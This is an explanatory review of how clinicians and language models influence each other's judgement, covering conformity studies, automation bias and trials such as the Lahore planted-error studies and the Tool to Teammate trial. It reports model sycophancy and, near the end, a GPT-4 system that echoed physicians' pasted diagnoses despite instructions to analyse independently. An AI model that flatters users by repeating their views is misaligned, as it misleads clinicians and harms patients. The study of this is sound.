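# How clinicians and language models influence each other's judgement in medical and psychiatric teams

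## How clinical teams decide, and why independent opinions matter

A multidisciplinary team (MDT) is a group of clinicians from several professions or specialties who decide together on a patient's diagnosis or care. It may include doctors, nurses, psychologists and social workers, and in cancer medicine it is often called a tumour board. Some of these clinicians now also consult a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. They see the model's opinion before they decide. The model's input often includes the clinician's opinion too, because the clinician typed it into the question or because it is in the patient's notes.

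This kind of influence can be useful, since a good reason should change a colleague's mind. It becomes a problem when it leads to deference, which here means adopting another party's judgement because it is theirs, beyond what their reasons or evidence justify. A second opinion protects a patient only to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. It therefore has to be an independent judgement, meaning one that somebody forms before seeing the opinion it will check and without influence from it. Clinical teams struggled to keep judgements independent long before language models arrived, and the difficulty begins with how they meet.

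### A meeting, step by step

Haines, Perkins and colleagues (2018), in *Multidisciplinary team functioning and decision making within forensic mental health*, observed 19 multidisciplinary team meetings at a medium-secure hospital in England for people with mental disorders who pose, or have posed, a risk to others. The hospital had redesigned these meetings after a discharged patient committed a serious offence and an enquiry raised concerns about how hierarchical the earlier meetings were.

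Before the meeting, each profession writes a summary about the patient. About nine people attend, including the consultant psychiatrist who is legally responsible for the patient, a trainee doctor, a nurse or ward manager, a psychologist, an occupational therapist and a social worker. The chair is a senior nurse from outside the ward who has no part in the patient's care. The chair works through an agenda, and the members add to their summaries and mostly discuss risk, such as whether the patient may have leave. This discussion takes about half an hour. The patient comes in at the end, for five minutes on average, and by then the staff have generally made their decision. The minutes list the action points.

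Everybody is formally meant to contribute equally, but only the psychiatrist can sign the forms for leave, and the team makes no key decisions when the psychiatrist is away. The team most often deferred to the psychiatrist, while other members rolled their eyes, shook their heads or looked round to see how colleagues were reacting. Psychologists attended only half of the meetings. Nurses often complained in interviews that colleagues sidelined them, but Haines and colleagues saw nurses' opinions affect decisions, so the nurses' position is harder to judge.

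Cancer meetings run much faster. At the Swiss centre in *Team functioning across different tumour types*, physicians register cases in a shared database, the treating physician presents the patient, and the team reviews imaging and pathology and records its decision. For *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2023) filmed 30 meetings of three British teams, which discussed 822 cases at about three minutes each. In the 24 discussions they analysed closely, surgeons did 47% of the talking, specialist nurses 4% and meeting coordinators 1%, though nurses in the colorectal team reached 15%. The recommendation goes onto an outcome sheet, and in one exchange an oncologist tells a nurse to write it there and the nurse says okay.

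Psychiatric teams can decide less formally. *Decision making on (dis)continuation of long-term treatment in mental health services* describes teams in which two to four people usually made the decision, and no team had a formal rule about how many must consent. Clear decisions were rare, and were most likely when the professional who introduced the case was already strongly convinced that treatment should end.

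In *Use of a formal consensus development technique to produce recommendations*, Raine, Nic a' Bháird and colleagues (2015) convened a panel of 16 health professionals, policy-makers and patient representatives to improve such practices. Their 21 recommendations for mental health meetings include a documented plan for every patient, a named person to carry out each decision, electronic action points and training for chairs. The panellists rated every proposal privately, both before they met and after discussing it. The recommendations don't include private ratings by MDT members, so a team could follow all of them and still have no record of what each member thought before the discussion.

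### Conformity, hidden profiles and silence

That missing record matters because people adjust what they say to what they have just heard. In experiments by the psychologist Asch in the 1950s, one person judged the length of a line aloud just after a group of apparent peers had given a wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons why that person might go along with the group. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, as when a clinician concludes that there is probably a shadow on a scan because three colleagues see one. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, whatever one privately believes.

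In their experiment, 101 students made two series of 18 line judgements. On 12 judgements in each series, three supposed fellow participants gave the same plainly wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the others' mistake, whereas Asch's control subjects, judging alone, had averaged fewer than one. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons still averaged 5.92, although some of them had not understood that their answers were anonymous. When the experimenters told another group of students, also behind partitions, that they were a team competing for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47.

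Students made fewer errors when they wrote down their answer before hearing anyone else's. Face to face, errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67, even though the students did not sign the sheet and knew that nobody would collect it. An erasable pad helped less, cutting errors among students behind partitions from 5.92 to 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink on paper felt more public. Matching lines is far easier than diagnosing a patient, but the students conformed somewhat more when they judged the lines from memory, which suggests that an uncertain clinical question leaves more room for influence.

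A group can also go wrong without any pressure, because of what its members happen to discuss. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best on the full information, with eight good points to each rival's four. When every student read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each student. Together the four students still had all eight, and the experimenters had warned them that others in the group might have information they lacked, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this way of distributing information a hidden profile.

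Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact four people know has four chances of coming up in discussion, while a fact only one person knows has one. People also tend to bring up whatever supports the option they already prefer. All seven groups that found the hidden answer had started with at least two members who favoured A, so discussion alone seems rarely to have uncovered it. Lu and colleagues later pooled 65 such experiments and found, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when every member had all the information.

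Medical training does not stop teams from focusing on information that everyone already has. The scoping review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* reports a 2000 study by Christensen, which found that diagnostic teams mentioned more shared than unshared information about a case. The teams were also less likely to reach the right diagnosis when members had limited information, and experience made no significant difference. On a psychiatric ward, a night nurse might be the only one who saw the patient hiding tablets, while everyone else has read an admission letter attributing the relapse to a drug that does not work.

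The night nurse may also decide to keep quiet. In *Exploring non-physician care professionals' roles in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, nurses and social workers said that a room full of physicians deterred them from speaking and that they worried non-medical information would seem irrelevant. They found it easier to speak when a general practitioner was present. In *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016) point to the authority gradient, the difference in standing between members, which can be large when a senior clinician chairs. Surgeons chaired all the meetings in their sample of 1,045 case reviews.

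A psychologist at the forensic hospital described a team ethos in which members who had not originally agreed with a decision would still champion it. That may be good for the patient's care once the decision stands, but it also means that nobody can tell from the outcome which members were convinced and which were being loyal. Apparent unanimity may be a false consensus, in which members agree because they copied one another. The evidence on speaking up comes from observation and interviews, so it shows that juniors hold back but not how often the decision would have been different if they had spoken.

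### When one of the opinions comes from a machine

Over-reliance on a machine's output is called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides it into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a prescribing program proposes the standard dose of a blood thinner, and the doctor approves it even though he saw an hour earlier that the patient's kidneys are failing. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A nurse might notice that a patient has become confused and is breathing fast, but not call the doctor because the monitoring software has raised no alarm for sepsis.

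Anchoring is the tendency of people and models to shift their later judgements towards the first opinion they see. It can happen without social pressure or any special trust in the source. For example, a referral letter that opens with "panic attacks" can influence how the reader interprets everything after it, including the heart tracing.

A doctor who rejects good advice harms patients, as does one who accepts bad advice, so distrusting all machines is not a solution. Researchers therefore speak of "appropriate reliance", which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often a clinician accepts advice does not measure this. If a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, a clinician who accepts all 100 recommendations accepts the 20 wrong ones too and contributes no judgement.

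All these terms except appropriate reliance describe an error or bias that a clinician can show towards a machine. A language model also has a failing of its own, sycophancy, which is its tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. An older hospital alert could not do this because it follows a fixed rule. When a potassium result passes a limit, the same box appears on the screen whatever the doctor thinks. Deutsch and Gerard had already considered influence from "a measuring or computing machine" and expected it to be informational and to run in one direction only.

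A language model gives reasons with its advice, and when a doctor objects, it may offer a better argument or back down. It also takes in the doctor's own words, so it can repeat a diagnosis from the notes as if it had reached it independently, an effect called content steering. In a team, the model resembles a member who has read only the admission letter, because it has the facts everyone has but not what the night nurse saw. If Stasser and Titus are right about how discussion works, showing a model's summary on the meeting-room screen should give the shared facts one more chance to come up, though their experiment did not involve machines.

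### What agreement is worth

A small calculation puts a figure on the cost of copying. Suppose that a doctor and a language model each answer a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and that each is wrong 20% of the time. Call this error rate q. Let ρ stand for the correlation of their errors: it is 0 when one party's mistake gives no clue to the other's, and 1 when they always err together. Both are then wrong in a share of cases equal to

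q² + ρq(1 − q).

The first term is the chance that both are wrong if their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The second is the amount added when their errors are correlated, 16% multiplied by ρ. Correlation raises the chance that both are right by the same amount, to (1 − q)² + ρq(1 − q). With only two possible answers, two parties who are both wrong always agree.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
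|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The last column shows the share of agreements that are correct, for example 64 out of 68 in the top row. When errors are independent, an agreed answer is wrong about one time in 17. When one party copies the other, it is wrong one time in five, the same as a single opinion, yet agreement rises from 68% of cases to all of them. A hospital that judged its system by how often doctor and model agree would therefore find copying the most reassuring arrangement, even though it protects patients least.

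Members of a group can make the same error without copying each other. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each alone would vote guilty, but their combined evidence is three facts to two for acquittal. Similarly, a doctor and a model working from the same incomplete letter may make the same mistake even if neither had access to the other's answer.

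Independent opinions make a team more accurate only if it usually picks the right side when they differ. In the table, independent parties disagree in 32% of cases. If the team settles these by tossing a coin, it is right in 80% of all cases (64% plus half of 32%), no better than one opinion. The result is the same if the senior doctor always prevails and is wrong as often as everyone else. A team that picks the right side in three out of four disagreements is right in 88% of cases, while one that picks the wrong side more often than not does worse than either party alone.

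So the gain depends on noticing the disagreement and resolving it well, which methods for pooling separate opinions and protecting dissent are meant to improve. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which deciding together helped pairs of similar ability but hurt pairs of unequal ability. Depending on the question, a doctor may be much better or much worse than a language model.

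Teams do not resolve every disagreement in the meeting. Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016), in *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, observed 35 meetings at three head and neck cancer centres in the north of England. Members often had a clear view of which treatment was best. When they disagreed, the team had to work out how to explain the disagreement to the patient, and members recognised that the clinician who explained it might frame the options to favour their own view.

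## The Lahore trials: trained physicians given wrong chatbot advice

To measure how far clinicians defer to a language model, researchers need cases in which they know the model is wrong, and the easiest way to get these is to insert errors by hand. Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues did this in a randomized trial in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025. They reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, first as a preprint and then in the journal *NEJM AI*.

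### Errors planted in half of the cases

The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to word questions for them and how to check their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. For each case, they could use conventional reference sources and choose whether to open a recommendation from ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

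According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but detectable by trained doctors. Under the registered scoring, physicians name three leading diagnoses and earn a point for each plausible one, plus a point for each correct finding that supports or opposes it. They then choose the most likely diagnosis, which earns 18 points if it is the most accurate answer and 9 if it is merely reasonable. They can also propose up to three next steps, such as further tests, for at most one point each. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received, and the total was converted to a percentage.

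Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered the altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average for the altered-advice group includes physicians who never saw the errors.

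The meaning of the 14-point loss depends on the scoring. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the version registered in April 2025, gave the best top diagnosis only 2 points, less than a tenth of the mark. If the later scheme allows one supporting and one opposing finding per diagnosis, the maximum is 30 points and the top diagnosis makes up 60% of the mark. The 18.3-point fall in top-diagnosis accuracy would then account for about 11 of the 14 points, and weaker lists of evidence and next steps for the rest.

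Both groups had correct advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the altered cases, at about 28 points per case. However, a physician who notices one error may also start to doubt the chatbot's correct advice, and some of the loss would then come from the error-free cases. The overall averages are consistent with either explanation.

The 14- and 28-point figures are not estimates of what a physician would lose in practice, where a good model should be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. If it were wrong in one case out of 20 and each error still lowered the physician's score on that case by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, before counting any gain from good advice in the other 19. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a physician who has seen the model be right for weeks has less reason to check it.

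*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and offered a category on a rating scale, whereas ChatGPT's answers come with supporting arguments in fluent prose. The review describes it as plausible that such prose makes over-reliance worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

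### Would a wrong colleague have done the same damage?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, objected to calling the Lahore result automation bias. They think the trial shows how inaccurate information affects a diagnosis, whatever its source. Qazi and colleagues compared right and wrong advice from the same chatbot. Anyone who takes advice will do worse when it is bad, and a physician might have followed the same wrong paragraph just as readily from a senior consultant or a textbook.

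Older evidence supports them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes research in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The wrong answers that students followed in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment also came from people.

One argument for the original label is that the physicians had the means to find the errors. They had the facts of the case, other reference sources and training in this kind of checking, and the researchers had designed the errors to be detectable. Following the advice anyway would count as a commission error. But every physician in the trial was offered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the trial doesn't show how often comparable physicians would have got these cases right on their own. If the cases were hard enough, following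 the advice may have been reasonable.

Separating the two explanations would take a group that receives the same text, right and wrong, under a colleague's name. Call the average scores with right and wrong advice R and W, and mark them m for the machine and c for the colleague. The part of the loss that is specific to machines is then

(Rm − Wm) − (Rc − Wc).

Suppose wrong advice lowers physicians' scores by 28 points when it is labelled as ChatGPT's. If the same advice also lowers them by 28 points under a consultant's name, the difference is zero and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If it lowers them by only 18 points under the consultant's name, the remaining 10 points are a bias towards machines. The difference could even be negative, since many physicians may trust a named consultant more than software.

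A group with no advice would be needed to tell how much of the 14-point difference is harm from the altered advice and how much is help that the treatment group didn't get. In the abstract for a 2026 talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi described the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the physicians in the comparison group had correct advice available for every case. If physicians without advice would have averaged 73% on these vignettes, for example, then the altered advice had little net effect on the treatment group's average, because good advice on three cases made up for bad advice on the others.

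Other trials do include an unassisted group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial by the Lahore researchers, which tested whether access to a language model improved diagnosis among 60 licensed physicians with AI training. Its scores can stand in for the missing unassisted group only if the cases and marking were the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a more relevant simulated study, in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed the diagnostic accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline. Bad advice can therefore do harm as well as fail to help, though this finding does not show whether a colleague's bad advice would have done as much harm.

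Qazi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and their follow-up trial includes neither advice from a colleague nor an unassisted group. Rodman and Zwaan have since developed their position in *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI* (2026). According to *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, they want researchers to ask whether a clinician and a model together reason better than the clinician alone, and how their interaction can stimulate critical thinking. The first Lahore trial can't show whether the pair reasons better, because it had no clinicians working alone.

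The objection seems right about the name, but physicians with 20 hours of training still did markedly worse when the chatbot's advice was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it and look things up. The name matters when choosing a remedy. If the problem is misplaced trust in machines, telling physicians how often the machine fails should help. If any confident suggestion has the same effect, it may help more to have physicians commit to their own view before hearing anyone else's.

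### From forced reflection to a traffic light

In the early 2000s, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies", habits by which doctors make themselves consider alternatives to the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Designers of AI systems later borrowed the term for features meant to stop users from accepting a machine's answer too quickly.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to click to see its suggestion, some had to make their own choice first, and some had to wait while the suggestion loaded. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the features that worked best, and the features mainly helped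 people who enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations, which many designers try first, do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

In the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested nudges, a less intrusive approach that changes how people see a choice without restricting it. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw two cues designed to help physicians match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

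The registered design, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists under the same title, explains how the cues work. When a physician opens the panel with the advice, the top of it shows how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. This figure is the same for every case, and its purpose is to remind the physician that the model is fallible. Below it, next to the recommendation, is a coloured light specific to the case. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of the three ratings sets the colour:

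- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 60, 70 and 80 would average 70 and turn the light red. Ratings of 85, 90 and 95 would turn it orange. Green requires complete certainty from all three models, so correct advice may often come with an orange light.

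Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the 14-point loss in the first trial. The second trial didn't measure how much wrong advice lowered scores, because nobody in it received error-free advice throughout. It also used a different model and a different group of physicians, so its result doesn't show that the cues reversed about half of the first trial's loss.

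The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, and appropriate reliance depends on how they divide between right and wrong advice. Two different patterns could produce that average. The nudge might have added 15.2 points on each case with wrong advice and changed nothing on the others. It might also have added 21.2 points on the wrong-advice cases and lowered scores by 6 on the rest, because the orange light put physicians off good recommendations. In the second pattern, a hospital whose model was usually right would do worse overall with the lights, because it would lose 6 points in nearly every case and gain 21.2 only rarely.

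A trial registered by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) should be able to separate such effects. It uses simulated AI predictions, half of them deliberately misleading, and presents them with and without a confidence interval. It spreads the misleading predictions evenly across the display formats, so the researchers can see how each format changes the effect of good and bad advice.

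Another doubt about the coloured light is that GPT-5.1 both gives the advice and is one of the three models that rate it. This may have done little harm in the trial, because the researchers had put the errors into the recommendations themselves. In a hospital the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and a model that recommends a wrong diagnosis may well also rate it highly. Suppose that GPT-5.1 gives its own mistake a rating of 100 while the other two models give it 70 and 75. The average is about 82, and with a usual accuracy of 80% the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 72.5 and the light would be red.

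Replacing GPT-5.1 with a third outside model would only partly solve this, because models from different companies can still make the same mistake. The earlier calculation about a doctor and a model therefore applies to them too. Planted errors probably make the light look more reliable than it would be in use.

It is also unclear whether the nudge made physicians think harder. The coloured light gives them new information, much like a second opinion from three models. A physician could have scored better by ignoring the advice whenever the light was red, without examining the case more closely. This would still help patients when the light was right, but the physician would be deferring to the light. A test with some misleading lights, such as an orange one next to a planted error, would show how much judgement the physicians were adding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's decide-first design avoids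 this problem because it gives people no extra hint about whether the machine is right. Neither Lahore trial required physicians to record a diagnosis before they saw the model's, and the order of the two opinions may matter a good deal.

### Physicians' notes in two busy hospitals

The Lahore trials used written cases, so no patient could be harmed and no physician risked a lawsuit. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of deference among specialists treating real patients. Their chatbot, PreA, runs on a small version of GPT-4 and interviews patients on their phones before they see the specialist. It then writes a report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations.

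The trial took place at two hospitals in western China and included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. Patients were randomly assigned to use the PreA chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the PreA report before the patient came in. If the patient had not used PreA, they received only the patient's age and sex. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

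Tao and colleagues worried that specialists might simply adopt the chatbot's assessment. They therefore tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, could tell the notes that specialists wrote after reading a PreA report from the notes they wrote without one. The classifier's F1 score was 0.57. This measure combines two proportions: how many of the notes that the classifier labels as PreA notes really are (precision), and how many of the real PreA notes it finds (recall). It is calculated as

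F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing at random between two equal-sized groups scores about 0.5. The result did not differ significantly from chance (P = 0.81). Separate comparisons of history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans also found no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

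There is fairly good evidence that specialists did not copy PreA's reports wholesale. The reports were much more complete than the specialists' notes, so if specialists had routinely pasted them in, their notes should have looked different. But the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, where the specialist could read it but not easily transfer the text. The result may therefore be due more to the phone than to the specialists' independence, and a hospital that puts the report into the electronic record with a copy button should not expect the same.

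The test is weak at detecting subtler influence. This kind of classifier relies on features that are more common in one group of notes than in the other, while a suggested diagnosis affects one patient at a time. If PreA's reports led a specialist to change one patient's diagnosis from reflux to asthma and another's from asthma to reflux, both decisions would change, but the notes as a whole would contain the same number of each diagnosis. The same specialists also saw patients from all three groups, so anything they learned from PreA's reports could carry over to patients who had not used it and make the groups look more alike.

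Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did have some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA as useful or very useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 picked out its preliminary diagnoses as particularly valuable. Diagnoses that specialists find useful for decisions probably affect some of them, although a specialist might value a diagnosis as reassurance.

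Tao and colleagues also compared PreA's reports with the notes that specialists then wrote. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and they disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% across history, diagnosis and tests. In the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. For diagnosis, this was more than a quarter of all cases. When the notes included a diagnosis, it matched PreA's at least 92% of the time. The standard was lenient, since PreA could list up to three possible diagnoses and a match with an accepted alternative counted. The comparison can't show whether the agreement was so close because specialists followed the report or because both recognised common illnesses.

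A small change to the trial's design would make it possible to measure how much the chatbot, PreA, influences specialists' diagnoses. Every patient could talk to PreA, but specialists would see the reports for only a randomly chosen half. If their diagnoses matched 80% of the unseen reports and 92% of the visible ones, the 12-point difference would be the chatbot's influence. An independent panel could then judge whether the changed diagnoses were better or worse. In the actual trial, patients in the comparison group never used PreA, so there were no unseen reports to compare.

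Expert raters gave PreA's diagnoses an average of 4.49 out of 5 for quality and the specialists' written diagnoses 2.49, though the specialists' score may be unfairly low because many of their notes were blank. If PreA's reports really were that good and the specialists were not influenced by them, that would also be a failure of appropriate reliance.

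## The Tool to Teammate trial: who gives an opinion first

Physicians can also do worse by not using good advice, which may have happened in an American trial in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The vignettes described real patients and came from a collection that an earlier team had used to test diagnostic software in the 1990s. They had never been released publicly, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training text.

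The answers had the same parts as those in the first Lahore trial, but the parts carried different weights. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the chatbot gave up to 15 points for the three possible diagnoses and their evidence, and up to 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps.

The physicians' median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. The physicians in the ChatGPT group did use the chatbot, as every surviving transcript showed.

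The physicians may have read good answers and rejected them, or they may never have got such good answers. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several attempts and always included the vignette, whereas the physicians had no training in how to question the model and could ask it as much or as little as they liked. Goh and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation and suggested that hospitals could build well-worded instructions into the software.

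### One system, two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the 2024 trial, tried this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They kept the six vignettes and the marking scheme but replaced ordinary ChatGPT with a custom version of GPT-4. They customised it with a long system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how to work through a case with a physician, and did not retrain the model. Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all were in internal medicine, and just over half were still in specialist training.

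In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians pasted the vignette into the system and read the model's analysis before writing their own answers. The analysis listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps, more than the physicians had to give, because the researchers wanted to broaden the physicians' thinking. In the AI-second workflow, 43 physicians first wrote their answers using conventional sources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read the model's analysis, and revised or confirmed their answers.

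The system could then produce a synthesis, a table comparing both sets of diagnoses. Each row gave a diagnosis, its source (the physician, the model or both) and a short critique. A row might list a clot in the lung as the physician's suggestion, with breathlessness as evidence for it and a normal oxygen level as evidence against it. The model was supposed to give AI-second physicians the synthesis straight after its analysis, but left it out in 10% of their cases. The synthesis was optional for AI-first physicians. Everyone could then question the model freely.

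Physicians averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group, compared with 75% for conventional resources. The 75% is the average for the answers that AI-second physicians gave before consulting the model, not the score of a separate group, so the rise to 82% is a change within the same people. Part of that rise could come from taking a second look at the case, since no group took a second look without the model for comparison. Physicians who expected help might also have put less effort into their first answers, but this probably made little difference, because 75% is close to the 74% that unassisted physicians scored in 2024.

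The article gives three different figures for the model's own score. Everett and colleagues calculated the score from the model's first responses in the AI-first group, when the conversation did not yet contain a physician's answers. They randomly selected five responses for each vignette, and graders marked these 30 responses without knowing that a machine had written them. The results section gives 87%, which is apparently the mean, since it appears beside the physicians' means. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, and the 90% in the abstract is probably this median rounded up. A few poor responses among many good ones would pull the mean below the median.

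The physicians' 85% and 82% are means, so the model's 87% is the fairer comparison. By that figure, AI-first physicians scored 2 points below the model, compared with 5 points using the abstract's figure. The difference between the physicians and the model was not statistically significant. The model's score is also a little uncertain because the graders counted only the first three of its seven next steps, and its instructions did not tell it to rank them.

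Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2024 to tailoring the model for collaboration. Their trial is only weak evidence for this, because it had no group that used ordinary ChatGPT. Their physicians were also more used to such tools and had to paste in the whole vignette, which alone may explain much of the gain. The AI-first physicians could skip the synthesis and still scored at least as well as the others.

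### What the order changed for physicians

The AI-first group led the AI-second group by 3.0 percentage points overall, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues had planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so the trial could easily miss a 3-point one. The interval still makes it unlikely that AI-second is better by more than about 2 points on cases like these. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people, and the AI-first group completed 108 cases while the AI-second group completed 146.

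On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of the 4 available. The two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The uncertainty in the 8.9-point lead is probably larger than the interval shows, because the researchers' test treated every case as separate, although each physician contributed about four and cases from the same physician tend to resemble each other. The interval already comes close to zero, so the lead deserves some caution.

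The effect of the model's opinion is clearer in the AI-second group, because each physician had recorded an answer before seeing it. After reading the model's analysis, physicians scored higher on actionable decisions in 52 cases (36%) and lower in 12 (8%). The improvements added 102 points and the declines removed 13, for a net gain of 89 points over 146 cases. That is about 0.6 points per case, or 15% of the points available. In eight cases, the physician's score rose from zero to the maximum.

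The score therefore got worse in nearly one in five of the cases where it changed. Everett and colleagues do not report whether the model misled these physicians or they simply changed their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, once alone and once with an AI's estimate. Inaccurate advice overturned a correct independent judgement at a rate of 7%. The tasks and measures differ too much for the similar figures to mean much.

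Both teams of researchers could count such reversals only because the experts had also answered alone. If an AI-first physician dropped a correct hunch after reading the model's analysis, the data would not include that hunch. The AI-first workflow may have produced more or fewer of these losses than the AI-second workflow. Its higher average shows only that gains outweighed losses, with a model that scored well above unassisted physicians on these vignettes.

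### How the model's opinion came to depend on the physician's

The system prompt instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering anything the physician had written. During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the model's supposedly independent lists in the AI-second group looked a lot like the physicians' lists, so Everett and colleagues added an unplanned comparison.

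The researchers randomly chose 29 cases from each group, 14 from one vignette and 15 from another. For the AI-second cases, they checked whether the three diagnoses the physician had pasted in also appeared in the list the model then produced. A physician and a model will often list the same diseases independently, so the researchers also estimated how often matches would occur by coincidence. They did this by comparing the AI-second physicians' diagnoses with the model's lists for the same vignettes in the AI-first group, where it hadn't been given a physician's answers. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether two differently worded items meant the same thing.

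In the AI-second group, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%). In the AI-first comparison, this happened in one case (3%). For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases. If the model had followed its instructions, the overlap would have been roughly the same in both groups.

The instruction probably failed because the physicians' answers were in the conversation along with the vignette. A language model bases its response on the whole conversation, and telling it to set part of the text aside does not remove that part. A few participants in the AI-second group broke the rules by pasting in only the vignette, and they would have received a more independent opinion than those who followed the procedure.

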